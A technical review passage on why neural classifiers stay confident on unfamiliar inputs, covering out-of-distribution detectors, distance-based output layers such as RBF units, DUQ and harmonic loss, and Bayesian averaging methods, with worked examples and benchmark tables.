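A second test shows that detectors also fail to use information that the features do contain. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, using the outliers themselves to choose the components. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the components that worked best for one outlier set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing which outliers to expect.

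Their simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on only cats, trucks and airplanes. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost completely overlapped those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Separating cats from trucks and airplanes doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs.

Label uncertainty does not reliably distinguish outliers from in-distribution images. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so uncertainty about their labels is justified even though they are in-distribution. Logit scores separated these photographs from an outlier set called ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Images of striped textures belong to no ImageNet class, but the network's predictions for them were about as uncertain as for familiar images, so detection was close to chance.

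Larger models made fewer of these errors but still made some. The table gives the false-acceptance rate of softmax confidence for a ResNet-50 and for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

| Outlier set | ResNet-50 | ViT-G/14 DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 56.2% |
| Textures | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 70.3% | 44.8% |

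The average across 14 models and these three sets was 66.5%. The oracle was more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, even with the largest model's features.

The problem also occurs with text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted at least 95% of outliers based on image captions. For outliers based on questions about Wikipedia, the paper's text gives a rate above 92%, but its table lists 83% to 88%.

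Li and colleagues also tried adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores. This helped some models detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets. When outliers have the same features as in-distribution inputs, both scores fail on the same inputs.

Even a perfect model of the familiar data may not give the best outlier detector. Li and colleagues consider familiar data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring each point by its true density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A wrong model whose mean is far below 0 gives 0.92, because it ranks larger values as more likely to be outliers, and these outliers tend to be larger than the familiar data. If the outliers had mean −2 instead, the same model would do far worse than chance.

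### Replies to the critique

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) replies that some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. In one document test, the supposed outlier class had been part of the training data, so the detector correctly treated it as familiar, and its AUROC was 0.326. After Balachandran removed the class from the training data and retrained the models, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

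This correction removes one source of error but leaves Li and colleagues' main argument intact, and Balachandran calls the two findings complementary. Across 19 clean settings, a linear classifier given outlier labels reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. The information needed to separate the outliers was present, but the detectors could not identify which direction to use without labels.

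In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated that direction from unlabelled test data. They applied the same noise, blur or weather effects to familiar images and outliers. The AUROC of detectors that relied on training statistics fell to about 0.5 on their ImageNet benchmark, but the two groups remained separable along the line between their average features. Their method updates its estimate of this line with each batch of test images, and its AUROC was at least 9 points higher than that of earlier methods.

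In the main tests, half of every batch was outliers. The method therefore learns about the outliers from the batch itself, which a detector that judges one input at a time can't do. This supports Li and colleagues' view that a classifier trained only on familiar classes lacks some of the information it needs, but it also shows that the missing information can sometimes be obtained without labels.

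### Benchmark results in 2026

*OpenOOD v1.5*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, standardised many of these tests and set up a public leaderboard. No score performs best in every condition. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on the OpenOOD ImageNet benchmark for Swin-T, a small image transformer. On textures, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.833 for softmax confidence. On SSB-Hard, a set of classes similar to those in ImageNet, nearest-neighbour distance did worse, with 0.611 compared with 0.718. ASH, which prunes and rescales activations before computing the energy, averaged 0.454 over five outlier sets, below the chance level of 0.5.

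The hardest recent test comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which collects 655 images from the validation set that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, mislabeled as "electric ray". Annotators checked each image against similar classes and kept it only if they could agree on what it showed. Because these outliers come from the same source as the familiar images, a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style.

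The table gives results for EVA02-L, a large transformer with 91.5% accuracy on corrected ImageNet labels. For each outlier set and measure, the table shows the best result from 21 detectors. These figures are optimistic because a real user couldn't choose the detector after seeing the outliers.

| Outlier set | False-acceptance rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO (hand-checked images) | 16.9% | 0.967 |
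| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

Across eight supervised networks, the lowest false-acceptance rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B (6.7 billion parameters) with a version of the Mahalanobis distance that normalises the features. The set has only 655 images, but the sampling error is at most about 4 points either way, much too small to explain the difference from the easier sets. ImageNet's training images may contain similar labelling errors, in which case the networks have partly learned to accept such outliers.

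Models that compare images with text detected outliers better when given additional labels outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each class to use as these labels. With them, the best model, SigLIP2-g, wrongly accepted 51.3% of the outliers, compared with 71.8% using its logits for the ImageNet classes alone. Adding a general list of words from a dictionary-like database lowered the rate only to 51.2%. Using the outliers' true names as additional labels lowered it to 6.0%, so the model's features already separated most of these images from the known classes.

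## Output layers based on distance to the data

The detectors above leave the classifier's last layer as it is. A more direct remedy replaces w·z with a response that shrinks as z moves away from a stored centre. The usual choice is the RBF unit

exp(−γ||z − c||²)

where c is the centre and γ controls how quickly the response falls. With γ = 1, the response is 1 at the centre, 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.0001 at distance 3.

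### Confidence that falls with distance

Suppose there is one feature, x, and two classes with centres c = 1 and c = −1. Each class has the logit 5 exp(−½(x − c)²), and a softmax turns the two logits into probabilities. The last column shows a linear classifier with a logit gap of 4.32x, which gives the same confidence at x = 1.

| x | Logit gap, RBF | Confidence, RBF | Confidence, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
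| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4.32 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| 2 | 2.98 | 0.952 | 0.9998 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.663 | 0.999998 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.514 | 0.99999997 |

The RBF classifier has nearly the same confidence at x = 0, between the classes, as at x = 4, beyond both. But the raw responses of its two units are much larger at x = 0, where both are 0.61, than at x = 4, where neither exceeds 0.011.

### The RBF theorem

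Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in every direction. Their network has one RBF unit on each training point xₗ, and the logit of class k is a weighted sum of the responses:

fₖ(x) = Σ αₖₗ exp(−γ||x − xₗ||²)

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their coefficients, and let α be the largest such total. Every response is at most exp(−γr²), so no logit gap can exceed α exp(−γr²). The theorem states that if

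r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(α / ln(1 + Kε))

then every class has a probability within ε of 1/K.

The proof starts from the condition on r, which makes every logit gap at most ln(1 + Kε). The probability of class k is 1 divided by the sum of exp(fⱼ − fₖ) over all K classes, and each of those terms lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε. The probability is therefore at most (1 + Kε)/K, which equals 1/K + ε. A similar calculation gives the lower limit.

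With ten classes, ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and α = 100, the required distance is about 2.64. Beyond this distance, no class has a probability above 0.11. Larger coefficients have little effect because α appears inside a logarithm, so raising α from 100 to 1,000 increases the distance to just 3.04. Widening the units has more effect, and reducing γ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the distance by ten.

The theorem explains why the RBF network in the 2014 noise experiment made no errors. But this network has no hidden layers, so r is a distance between inputs. Hein and colleagues wrote that proving a similar result for a class of neural networks is a very important open problem.

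### When the distances cancel

Using distances isn't enough by itself. Suppose the logit of class k is −τ||z − mₖ||², where mₖ is the class's centre and τ is a scale that all classes share. Multiplying out the square gives

−τ||z||² + 2τ mₖ·z − τ||mₖ||²

The squared term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves a linear layer, as with Gaussian classes of equal variance.

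Centres at 1 and −1 with τ = ½ reproduce the earlier example of two Gaussian classes. At x = 10 the logits are −40.5 and −60.5. Both are very low, but the gap of 20 still gives the class centred at 1 a softmax probability close to 1.

Giving each class its own scale τ prevents the cancellation, but the softmax is still confident far from the data. There, the class with the smallest τ has the highest logit in every direction, and its margin over the other classes grows with ||z||².

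A classifier can avoid the cancellation by rejecting any input whose distance to the nearest centre exceeds a fixed threshold. It can also use the kernel value exp(−τ||z − mₖ||²) without dividing by the sum over classes. At x = 10, the larger of the two kernel values is only about 3×10⁻¹⁸ because neither centre is near.

### LeNet-5 and the constant for rubbish

The output layer of LeNet-5, a 1998 convolutional network for reading characters, computed distances. The last hidden layer produced a vector z of 84 features, and each class had a target vector of 84 values, initially +1 or −1, which formed a 7-by-12 picture of the character. The output for class k was the squared distance dₖ from z to that class's target, and the network predicted the class with the smallest distance.

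Habib Zadeh and colleagues write one of its two training losses, for an example of class y, as

d_y + ln(exp(−λ) + Σ exp(−dⱼ))

Without exp(−λ), this would be the cross-entropy loss of a softmax over negative squared distances, in which ||z||² cancels. The constant adds one more possible answer, rubbish, with the probability

exp(−λ) / (exp(−λ) + Σ exp(−dⱼ))

The rubbish class is the most probable whenever every squared distance dₖ exceeds λ. As the input moves farther from every target, the class scores −dₖ fall without limit, while the rubbish score stays at −λ.

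A constant logit for garbage fails in a linear classifier because the largest class logit eventually exceeds any constant. In the three-class example, the linear version has a garbage logit of 2, and the distance version has centres at radius 3 along the three weight vectors, with λ = 6. The table gives the probability of garbage along one weight vector for both versions.

| Radius | Linear logits | Distance scores |
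|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 3 (training data) | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | above 0.9999999 |
| 30 | 7×10⁻¹³ | above 0.9999999 |

With linear class logits, a constant garbage logit rejects short feature vectors but not long ones. To reproduce LeNet-5's behaviour, the garbage logit would have to be ||z||² − λ, which grows faster than any linear function of the feature vector z.

According to Habib Zadeh and colleagues, later researchers replaced LeNet-5's output with a softmax layer, which trained faster and was slightly more accurate. Distance outputs then largely disappeared from deep learning.

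### Precision, recall and training

Goodfellow and colleagues describe the choice between linear and RBF units as a trade-off between precision and recall. A linear unit responds to every input in a certain direction, so it detects many members of its class (high recall) but also responds too strongly to unfamiliar inputs (low precision). An RBF unit responds only near one point, so it rarely responds to the wrong thing (high precision) but misses class members that have moved or changed shape (low recall).

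In their 2014 test on adversarial digits, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of them, with an average confidence of only 1.2% on its mistakes. But its average confidence on clean digits was also low, at 60.6%.

Hidden layers could in principle provide the missing flexibility. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several deep models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but every model that resisted adversarial changes had high training error.

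A likely reason is that an RBF unit's response is almost flat far from its centre. With γ = 1, the slope is 0.74 at distance 1, 0.0007 at distance 3 and about 10⁻¹⁰ at distance 5. If a training example starts far from its class's centre, a loss that uses the raw response gives it almost no gradient towards that centre.

Krotov and Hopfield showed in 2017 that networks can have local responses without losing much accuracy on digits. They made rubbish images that their most ReLU-like network classified with an average confidence of 98.5%. On the same images, networks that compare inputs with stored, digit-like patterns had an average confidence of about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Their test accuracy was similar to that of the ReLU-like network. The experiment covers only fully connected networks on MNIST.

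### Deep-RBF networks

Habib Zadeh and colleagues returned to LeNet-5's approach in 2018 with a more general distance:

dₖ = ||Aₖᵀz + bₖ||ₚᵖ

Each class has its own matrix Aₖ and vector bₖ. With p = 1 the formula adds up absolute values, and with p = 2 it adds up squares. The loss is

d_y + Σ max(0, λ − dⱼ)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. It pulls z towards the correct class and pushes every wrong class out to at least λ. In LeNet-5's loss, the two terms nearly cancel once the correct class is clearly the nearest and lies within the margin, so training almost stops for that example. The newer loss keeps pulling. After training, the network rejects an input if its smallest distance exceeds a threshold T.

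Without rejection, the best deep-RBF network classified 99.23% of MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.06% for an ordinary network with the same hidden layers, a difference of 17 images out of 10,000. Training with LeNet-5's loss and the same distance formula gave 98.93%.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues set rejection thresholds that lowered accuracy to 98% or 95%, then attacked 100 digits, targeting all nine wrong classes for each. At the 98% threshold, a one-step attack succeeded for an average of 0.79 targets per digit against the deep-RBF network, compared with 1.80 against the ordinary network. An iterative attack succeeded for 3.93 targets against the deep-RBF network and 1.03 against the ordinary one, although it had to change the images about 3.5 times as much for the deep-RBF network. Adding noise to the training images lowered the 3.93 to 0.76. Rejection by distance was therefore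 much less effective against the iterative attack without noisy training, and tests on adversarial digits give only indirect evidence about how the network handles garbage inputs.

The most accurate version also loses part of the protection against confident predictions far from the data, because the region accepted as class k is unbounded in feature space. There are ten features, but each Aₖᵀz has only two components, so z can move in at least eight dimensions without changing its distance to class k. Fixing Aₖ to the identity matrix makes the regions bounded, but the best accuracy was then 98.61%.

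### DUQ

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, extended RBF outputs to larger image classifiers. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), gives each class a matrix W_c, a centre e_c and the kernel value

K_c = exp(−||W_c z − e_c||² / (2nσ²))

where n is the number of components in e_c and σ sets the width. DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value and uses that value as its confidence. It doesn't normalise the values, so they can all be close to zero.

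For example, *probly* (2026) uses 512 components and σ = 0.1. The kernel value is then 0.61 if every component of W_c z differs from the centre by 0.1, and 0.011 if every component differs by 0.3.

Two changes make training stable. First, the loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the correct class contributes −ln K_c. The logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves a squared distance, whose slope grows with distance instead of vanishing. Second, the centres are moving averages of the training features, which keeps them from changing abruptly between batches. With these changes, DUQ matched the accuracy of softmax networks on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

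On two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, DUQ was confident only near the data, while an ensemble of ordinary networks was uncertain only along the decision boundary. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that, on real images, DUQ matched or beat such ensembles at detecting digits among images of clothing and house numbers among CIFAR-10 images.

DUQ was harder to train on larger datasets. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not converge to a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet with a ResNet-50 until one of its training penalties was replaced.

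 The likely culprit was a gradient penalty, which DUQ needs because of a weakness that all distance outputs share.

### Feature collapse

A network can map outliers to the same features z as familiar data, which van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. No distance computed from z can detect this extreme form of overlap. An outlier that lands exactly on a class centre gets the highest possible kernel value.

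Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both normally distributed around zero, and a label that depends only on the sign of x₁. The best classifier ignores x₂, so it can give the input (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0). Whether the classifier should flag (1, 1000) as unusual depends on what x₂ means. An extreme value matters if x₂ is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels contain no information about which case applies.

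In a fully connected network, some collapse is unavoidable if the first layer is narrower than the input. With 784 pixels and 256 first-layer units, an image can move any distance within a subspace of at least 528 dimensions without changing any unit's input. Its features, and therefore its distance from every centre, stay the same, so no output layer can give the network the RBF theorem's guarantee in input space.

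### Keeping distances through the hidden layers

DUQ's gradient penalty is meant to prevent collapse. It adds this term to the loss:

λ(||∇ₓ Σ K_c||² − 1)²

The penalty applies when the summed kernel values change too quickly or too slowly as the input changes. A one-sided version, which penalises only fast changes, allows collapse because a constant function incurs no penalty. On the two moons dataset, the one-sided penalty gave much worse uncertainty estimates than the two-sided one.

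Van Amersfoort and colleagues concede that their explanation is speculative. At each input, the penalty controls the slope only in the direction of the gradient. For a 784-pixel image, that leaves 783 perpendicular directions in which the features can still collapse.

Spectral normalisation instead constrains every layer by limiting how much its weight matrix can stretch any vector. In a residual network, each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g multiplies distances by at most c, where c < 1, the block multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. The network is then bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it can't merge different inputs or push similar ones arbitrarily far apart.

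The guarantee can be weak. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, distances can shrink by a factor of about 1,000, so two images 100 apart could have features only 0.1 apart. The guarantee also does not hold for layers that reduce the number of dimensions, which image classifiers usually have.

Two later methods rely on this constraint. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) uses a Gaussian process as its output layer, so its predictions depend on similarity to the training data and return to a default far from it. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the softmax but also fits a Gaussian to each class's features. As *probly* describes it, DDU uses the softmax entropy to measure ambiguity between classes and the feature density to measure how unfamiliar an input is, which a softmax alone does not measure separately.

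In the 2022 experiments, spectral normalisation made it possible to train DUQ, but only with carefully chosen settings. With house numbers as outliers, DUQ's detection score was 88.7 ± 6.3, compared with 89.6 ± 1.6 for DDU and 82.9 for an ensemble. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites a finding by Postels and colleagues that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on the architecture and training choices.

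### Harmonic loss

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, proposed a distance output that needs neither an exponential nor a threshold. If dᵢ is the ordinary distance from z to the centre of class i, its probability is

pᵢ = dᵢ⁻ⁿ / Σ dⱼ⁻ⁿ

The class probabilities depend only on the ratios between the distances to the class centres. At a class's centre, the distance is zero and that class's probability is 1, so the loss has its minimum at finite weights. Far from all the centres, the ratios approach 1, so confidence approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

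How quickly this happens depends on the exponent n. The table again uses centres at 1 and −1.

| x | Softmax over −½d² | Harmonic, n = 1 | Harmonic, n = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.75 | above 0.9999999 |
| 10 | 1 − 2×10⁻⁹ | 0.55 | 0.996 |
| 100 | above 0.9999999 | 0.505 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | above 0.9999999 | 0.5005 | 0.514 |

Baek and colleagues used an exponent of n = 28 for a small version of the language model GPT-2, following their rule that n should be about the square root of the number of features. With n = 28, confidence doesn't fall below 0.55 until about 280 units out, even though the centres are 2 units apart.

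Performance was close to that of ordinary training. A one-layer MNIST classifier scored 92.49% with harmonic loss and 92.50% with cross-entropy. GPT-2 reached a validation loss of 3.146 with harmonic loss and 3.159 with cross-entropy (lower is better), although the harmonic model trained with a learning rate ten times higher. The formula implies low confidence on distant inputs, but Baek and colleagues studied interpretability and data efficiency, not outliers, so their experiments don't test this.

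Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, tried other distances on image classifiers and language models. Cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between z and the centre, gave the best overall results. It often matched or beat cross-entropy on images, though cross-entropy remained strong on Tiny-ImageNet, the hardest image set. But cosine distance ignores the feature norm, so, like detectors that normalise the features, it misses inputs whose features point in a familiar direction but have an unusually large norm.

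### A direct comparison in 2026

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, 2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes, with five runs per method. Networks trained with cross-entropy and with a distance-based prototype loss had similar accuracy. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC on both near and far outliers.

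This result provides little evidence about absolute distance. The prototype loss uses a softmax over negative squared distances with one shared scale, and the detector used the confidence or entropy of that softmax. The squared length of z cancels from both scores, so the comparison was between two classifiers whose differences between logits are linear in z.

One network in the study did use an absolute distance as its outlier score, the distance to the nearest training example. It was trained with triplet loss, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. It was not among the methods that Genç and colleagues found comparable in accuracy. They caution that each result reflects both the training method and the score, so the study can't show how the prototype network would have done with a threshold on its smallest distance.

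## Averaging over uncertain weights

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training data almost as well. Their decision boundaries nearly coincide around the data and spread apart farther out. Suppose five such classifiers are all almost certain about a distant point, but four assign it to class 1 and one to class 2. Averaging their probabilities gives class 1 a probability of only about 0.8.

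Bayesian methods average predictions over all possible weights. Each set of weights counts according to how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand (its prior probability). Nobody can compute this average exactly for a neural network, so practical methods approximate it.

### Averaging a sigmoid

With two classes, let w be the difference between the weight vectors. Ignoring the bias, the logit gap is w·z. If the plausible values of w follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the gap follows a Gaussian with mean m = μ·z and variance v = zᵀΣz. We want the average of σ(gap) over the gap's distribution, where σ is the sigmoid.

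This average has no exact formula. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses an approximation from the early 1990s. It replaces σ(t) with Φ(√(π/8) t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The factor √(π/8) gives the two curves the same slope at zero.

The new average is the probability that an independent standard normal variable ε is below √(π/8) × gap. The difference ε − √(π/8) × gap is also normal, with mean −√(π/8) m and variance 1 + πv/8, so the probability that it is negative is Φ(√(π/8) m / √(1 + πv/8)). Changing Φ back into a sigmoid gives

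averaged probability ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

The variance therefore acts like a temperature that differs from input to input. It shrinks the gap but never changes its sign, so the predicted class stays the same.

Doubling z doubles m and quadruples v. If m = δ and v = δ² along a ray, the confidence is as follows:

| δ | Single set of weights | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.804 |
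| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.829 |
| 100 | above 0.9999999 | 0.831 |

The averaged confidence levels off at σ(√(8/π)), or about 0.83. Far from the decision boundary, nearly every plausible classifier gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the average is the share of classifiers that predict class 1. The exact share is Φ(m/√v) = Φ(1), or about 0.84, close to the approximate value of 0.83.

Averaging caps confidence in this example, but confidence still rises with distance. Whether the classifier is less confident on a distant input than on the training data depends on how v compares with m in that input's direction.

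### The last-layer Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation gets Σ from a network that has already been trained. It centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and sets

Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹

where H measures how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change, I is the identity matrix, and σ₀² is the prior variance of each weight. If σ₀² = 10, a direction in which the curvature is 1,000 has a variance of about 0.001. A direction in which the loss is flat keeps the full variance of 10.

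In the last layer, the loss is flat in directions that the training features never use. Averaging therefore has the most effect on feature vectors that point in unfamiliar directions, as these invented values show:

| Feature vector | m | v | Single set of weights | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 5 | 0.25 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| Same direction, ten times longer | 50 | 25 | above 0.9999999 | 1 − 2.5×10⁻⁷ |
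| Unfamiliar direction | 5 | 100 | 0.993 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar direction, ten times longer | 50 | 10,000 | above 0.9999999 | 0.69 |

Averaging over uncertain weights reduces the effect of extrapolation in unfamiliar directions but does little about it in familiar ones. Like any method that uses only z, it can't help with overlap.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that for a two-class ReLU network, making only the last layer's weights uncertain is enough to keep the limiting confidence below 1. As an input moves outwards along a ray, its confidence under the approximation approaches a limit of at most

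σ(||μ|| / √(πλ/8))

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The bound holds because m is at most ||μ|| ||z|| and v is at least λ||z||², so the feature norm cancels. They proved a similar bound for a Gaussian over the weights of all layers.

The bound can be very loose. If ||μ|| = 2 and λ = 1, it allows a confidence of 0.96. If λ = 0.01, it allows about 1 − 10⁻¹⁴, which is no practical improvement over a bound of 1.

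A larger prior variance lowers confidence on distant inputs, but also on familiar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose the variance, σ₀², aiming for confident, correct predictions on held-out familiar images and high-entropy predictions on uniform noise. This tuning uses noise examples but doesn't require retraining the network.

### What happened in the experiments

For their two-class tests in 2020, Kristiadi and colleagues picked the two classes in each dataset that were hardest to tell apart. The outliers were noise images with every pixel value multiplied by 100.

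| Source of the two classes | Test images, ordinary | Test images, averaged | Noise, ordinary | Noise, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.999 | 0.794 | 1.000 | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.764 | 0.989 | 0.506 |
| SVHN | 0.994 | 0.807 | 0.988 | 0.512 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.535 |

After averaging, confidence separated the noise from test images with an AUROC of at least 0.936 on all four datasets. Temperature scaling left the average confidence on noise at 0.959 or higher. But averaging also lowered confidence on real test images by 19 to 28 percentage points without changing the predicted classes. If the MNIST classifier's accuracy was even roughly equal to its original confidence, its confidence of 0.794 after averaging is much too low.

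The theorem doesn't cover more than two classes, but the method often worked with more classes too. On noise scaled by 2,000, the ten-class CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell from 0.987 to 0.174, and its AUROC rose from 0.109 to 1.000. Its confidence on CIFAR-10 test images fell only from 0.971 to 0.928.

MNIST was an exception. With all ten digits, last-layer averaging left confidence on the scaled noise at 0.999, with an AUROC of 0.096. The choice of prior variance may explain this. Digit networks often give ordinary noise low confidence already, so tuning the variance on such noise gives little reason to increase it. A more elaborate approximation that treated the weights in every layer as uncertain reduced the confidence to 0.556 and raised the AUROC to 0.973, but it was much slower. Predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set took 151.0 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for last-layer averaging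 and 1.2 seconds for the original network.

For ordinary outliers, averaging changed the confidence values much more than the ranking. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers fell from 0.625 to 0.459, but its AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964.

Hoffmann and Klein applied the same last-layer method in their 2026 study of Alzheimer's disease, where the scan date is the input that moves away from the training data. They also built a version in which a second network uses a patient's earlier scans and disease stages to set the last-layer weights for that patient. The table gives the calibration error on scans made years after the training period.

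| Scan dates | Plain classifier | Plain, averaged | With patient history | With history, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2022 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Averaging helped in every case, but using the patient's history helped more. Even with averaging, the plain classifier wasn't useful. Its macro-F1 score, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, stayed at about 6% in both periods. Hoffmann and Klein chose the prior variance using a small amount of data from outside the training period, so that choice relied on some information about the shift.

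In the simulation with ten disease stages, averaging over weights reduced the calibration error outside the training period from 0.64 to 0.39, while accuracy stayed at 14%. The network's average confidence was therefore at most 53%, which may still have been far above its accuracy.

### Making the variance grow faster

The averaged confidence approaches a limit above one half because m and √v both grow in proportion to distance. It falls to 1/K only if the variance grows faster than the square of the distance. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) attribute the slower, quadratic growth to the finite number of ReLU units, because no more units switch on beyond a certain distance along a ray.

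The remedy adds infinitely many ReLU units. For a single input x, there is a unit max(0, x − c) at every position c above zero, each with a small random output weight whose mean is zero. When x is positive, the units with c below x are active, and each contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)². Integrating from c = 0 to c = x gives a total variance proportional to x³/3. Mirror-image units cover negative inputs, and for several inputs the method averages the variances.

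The method calculates the total variance of these units without storing them, adds random noise with that variance to every logit, and averages the softmax over many draws. The noise has mean zero and is small near the centre of the training data, so it has little effect on inputs similar to the training data.

If the variance in the earlier example becomes δ² + δ³/100, the confidence falls from 0.82 at δ = 10 to 0.76 at δ = 100 and 0.54 at δ = 10,000. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, under their approximations, for any number of classes K, every class's probability approaches 1/K along every ray. This happens because the noise, which has the same variance for every class, eventually outweighs the differences between the logits.

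The extra uncertainty is built in, not learned from the data. It makes confidence depend on distance from the centre of the data, which an ordinary last layer does not account for. But a feature vector near that centre gets almost no extra uncertainty, even if there is no data around it.

The practical version also adds noise based on the hidden layers' features, because an image with ordinary pixel values can still have unusual features. In 2020 tests, the false-acceptance rates, averaged over five outlier sets, were:

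| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| Extension, tuned on familiar images | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| Extension, tuned with noise images too | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The extension helped most on MNIST, where last-layer averaging had failed on distant noise. Tuning it with noise images slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, who include Kristiadi, argue in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024) that the extension was designed mainly for distant inputs, with nearby outliers a secondary concern. The table shows some benefit on ordinary outliers, but on CIFAR-100 the best version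 still accepted almost two thirds of them.

### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off a random selection of units each time, and averages the results. Both methods replace the Gaussian over weights with a few different networks.

Far from the data, each member of a ReLU ensemble usually gives one class a probability close to 1. The averaged confidence is therefore close to the largest share of members that predict the same class. With five members and two classes, that share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If each member independently had an 84% chance of predicting class 1, as in the example with m = δ and v = δ², all five would agree about 42% of the time, and the ensemble would then be as overconfident as a single network. Real members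 train on the same data, so they may agree even more often.

*Posterior Network* (2020) shows how badly dropout and ensembles can fail on distant inputs. Its tests used digit classifiers, with images of Japanese characters and clothing as outliers. When pixel values were scaled normally, detection scores out of 100 were 93 to 97 for dropout and 96 to 98 for ensembles. When the outliers' pixel values were left unscaled, and so ranged up to 255 instead of 1, the scores fell to 27 to 32 for dropout and 37 to 42 for ensembles.

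### Ulmer and Cinà's objection

Ulmer and Cinà argue that this failure is general. They consider a fixed number of ReLU classifiers, which can be ensemble members, dropout passes or samples from a Gaussian over weights, and let one input feature grow without limit. They prove that four measures of uncertainty then settle at fixed values:

- the largest averaged probability
- the variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over classes
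- the entropy of the averaged probabilities
- the mutual information, which is that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual members

Mutual information is meant to isolate disagreement between members. It is 0.50 if every member is certain but they split four to one, and zero, its minimum, if they are all certain of the same class.

The proof applies the single-network argument to each member, again assuming that the matrix V has no zero entries. If V has zero entries, the softmax of linearly changing logits still converges along a ray, so the measures level off in that case too.

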